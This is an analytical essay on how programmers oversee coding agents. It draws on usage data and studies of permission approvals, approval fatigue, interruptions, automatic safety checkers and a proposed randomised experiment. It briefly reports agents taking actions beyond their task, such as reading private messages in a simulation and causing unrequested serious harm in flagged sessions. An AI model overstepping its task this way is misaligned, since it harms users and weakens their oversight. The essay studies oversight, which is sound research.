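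Anthropic suggests that as users gradually come to trust the agent, they shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. It therefore argues against rules that would require approval of every action. The company sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the data fit its account.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than distrust. Most often, in 32% of cases, they did so to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

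The Decoder, a technology news site, reads the same figures more sceptically, noting that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. They may even intervene less often per action. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each message from a novice set off about 5 actions and each message from an expert about 12. If the same were true of new and experienced users, new users would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times. This is only an illustration, because "expert" in that study means someone who knows the subject of the task, not someone who has used Claude Code a lot.

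Baumann and colleagues provide independent figures from almost 18,000 sessions with various agents. Claude Code users interrupted about 4.5% of turns, and this rate stayed stable over the months covered. In about 46% of turns, they waited for the agent to finish and then objected in their next message. The sessions come from programmers who chose to publish their logs, and a language model classified the objections. The stable rate does not contradict Anthropic's findings, because it is measured across all users over time, not for individual users as they gain experience.

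### What an approval means

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That could be sensible, since most requests are for routine commands. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so they are willing to refuse when the decision seems to matter. Baumann and colleagues similarly found that presenting a finished plan made up 0.1% of the agent's actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption.

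Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to permission requests as they pile up, much as doctors do with alerts. To test for it, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

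The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than programmers working on their own projects. Testers who had already answered 50 requests may also have been hastier from the start. The experiment did not measure how many safe commands the checker would have blocked.

Even weak review can be worthwhile if the errors it catches are serious enough. Suppose that one command in 10,000 is dangerous, and that users refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of safe ones. They would then refuse about 2,200 safe commands for every dangerous one they stop, so their refusals reduce total harm if a dangerous command does more than about 2,200 times as much harm as a needless refusal. If a needless refusal wastes a minute, the threshold is about 37 hours of lost work, which a deleted database could easily exceed. This calculation leaves out the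 time users spend answering the other requests.

Programmers' accounts suggest that approval reflects both trust and fatigue. Salerno and colleagues also surveyed 115 practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 57% said they were more likely to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its maker. But 21% approved requests by default, and 34% had become less careful over time. Some interviewees blamed deadlines. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference.

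Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to check requests less closely. Of those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. These are self-reports, and only about a third of submissions remained after Wu and colleagues removed duplicates, careless answers and other unusable ones.

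In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated checker reviews each action and blocks risky ones, and the agent goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Since then, automatic approval has been an even weaker sign of trust, because many users have it without choosing it.

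### Whether the power to interrupt builds trust

The logs do not measure trust. Experienced users may trust the agent more *because* they can interrupt it, which would explain the February figures, but several other explanations predict much the same behaviour.

| Explanation | Automatic approval | Interruptions per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Being able to interrupt builds trust | Rises | Could rise or fall |
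| Users tire of permission requests | Rises | Rise, as users can no longer object beforehand |
| Cautious users leave | Rises | Could rise or fall |
| Models improve | Rises | Fall |
| Tasks get longer and harder | Rises | Rise |

The most experienced users were unusual. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and it published the results on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, including weekends.

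The whole increase in automatic approval could come from a change in which users remain, even if nobody changes their habits. Suppose that 30 of 100 new users use automatic approval in half of their sessions and the other 70 use it in 7%, for an average of 20%. If 24 of the first group and 6 of the second are still using the agent after 750 sessions, the average rises to 41%.

Some evidence suggests that people differ in these ways. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while the type of work accounted for only 2.1%. Anthropic found that novices gave up in 19% of sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. People who often give up on sessions are probably also more likely to stop using the product. Following the same users over time would show how much of the increase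 comes from changes in their habits.

Better models are a less complete explanation. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But experienced users interrupted more, and better models alone should have led them to interrupt less. Anthropic also notes that its longest turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. A benchmark called *SWE-Together* (2026) tests whether stronger models need fewer corrections by giving different agents the same tasks and a simulated user. This separates the effect of the model from that of the task, but because the user is simulated, the benchmark cannot measure whether people trust the model more.

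Changes in the work could explain both trends. Anthropic reports that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average task rose by 27%. The Next Web reports that the number of active Codex users grew fivefold in the first half of 2026, while requests for tasks estimated to take eight hours or more grew nearly tenfold, so requests for long tasks roughly doubled per user. Approving every step of a long task is tedious, and a hard task gives the user more reasons to step in. Anthropic mentions harder tasks as a possible reason for the rise in interruptions.

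In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents. Some might still refuse to use automatic approval if they couldn't do this, but that can't be tested with the usage data because all the users could interrupt.

### What a randomised comparison would have to measure

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic had not randomly assigned users to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in the work they did or in how cautious they were.

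The closest thing to a randomised comparison is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people without a professional software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the task. One group decided on every action. For the second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

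| | Decided every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules were the least protected. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the requests for actions beyond the task. Yet they felt about as much in control as the other groups. Automated review nearly halved the number of requests but didn't make people better at refusing the bad ones, though 18 requests may be too few to cause much fatigue.

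Yan assigned the last participants only to the group with rules, but excluding them gave a similar result. Nothing real was at stake, and Yan asked about control and willingness to use the assistant, not trust. The experiment didn't vary whether people could interrupt the assistant. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes another experiment, with 80 volunteers, that varied the information in each request, not the approval mode.

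No one seems to have run an experiment that would settle how being able to approve or interrupt a coding agent's actions affects programmers' trust in it. Researchers would randomly assign new users to manual or automatic approval and let only half of each group interrupt the agent. Everyone would use the same model for the same tasks, in an isolated environment where the agent could do no damage. Over several weeks, the researchers would measure how much people said they trusted the agent, how much work they gave it, and how many good and bad actions they stopped. They would also need to track who quit. If being able to interrupt builds trust, people on automatic approval should report more trust when they can interrupt the agent, even if they never do.
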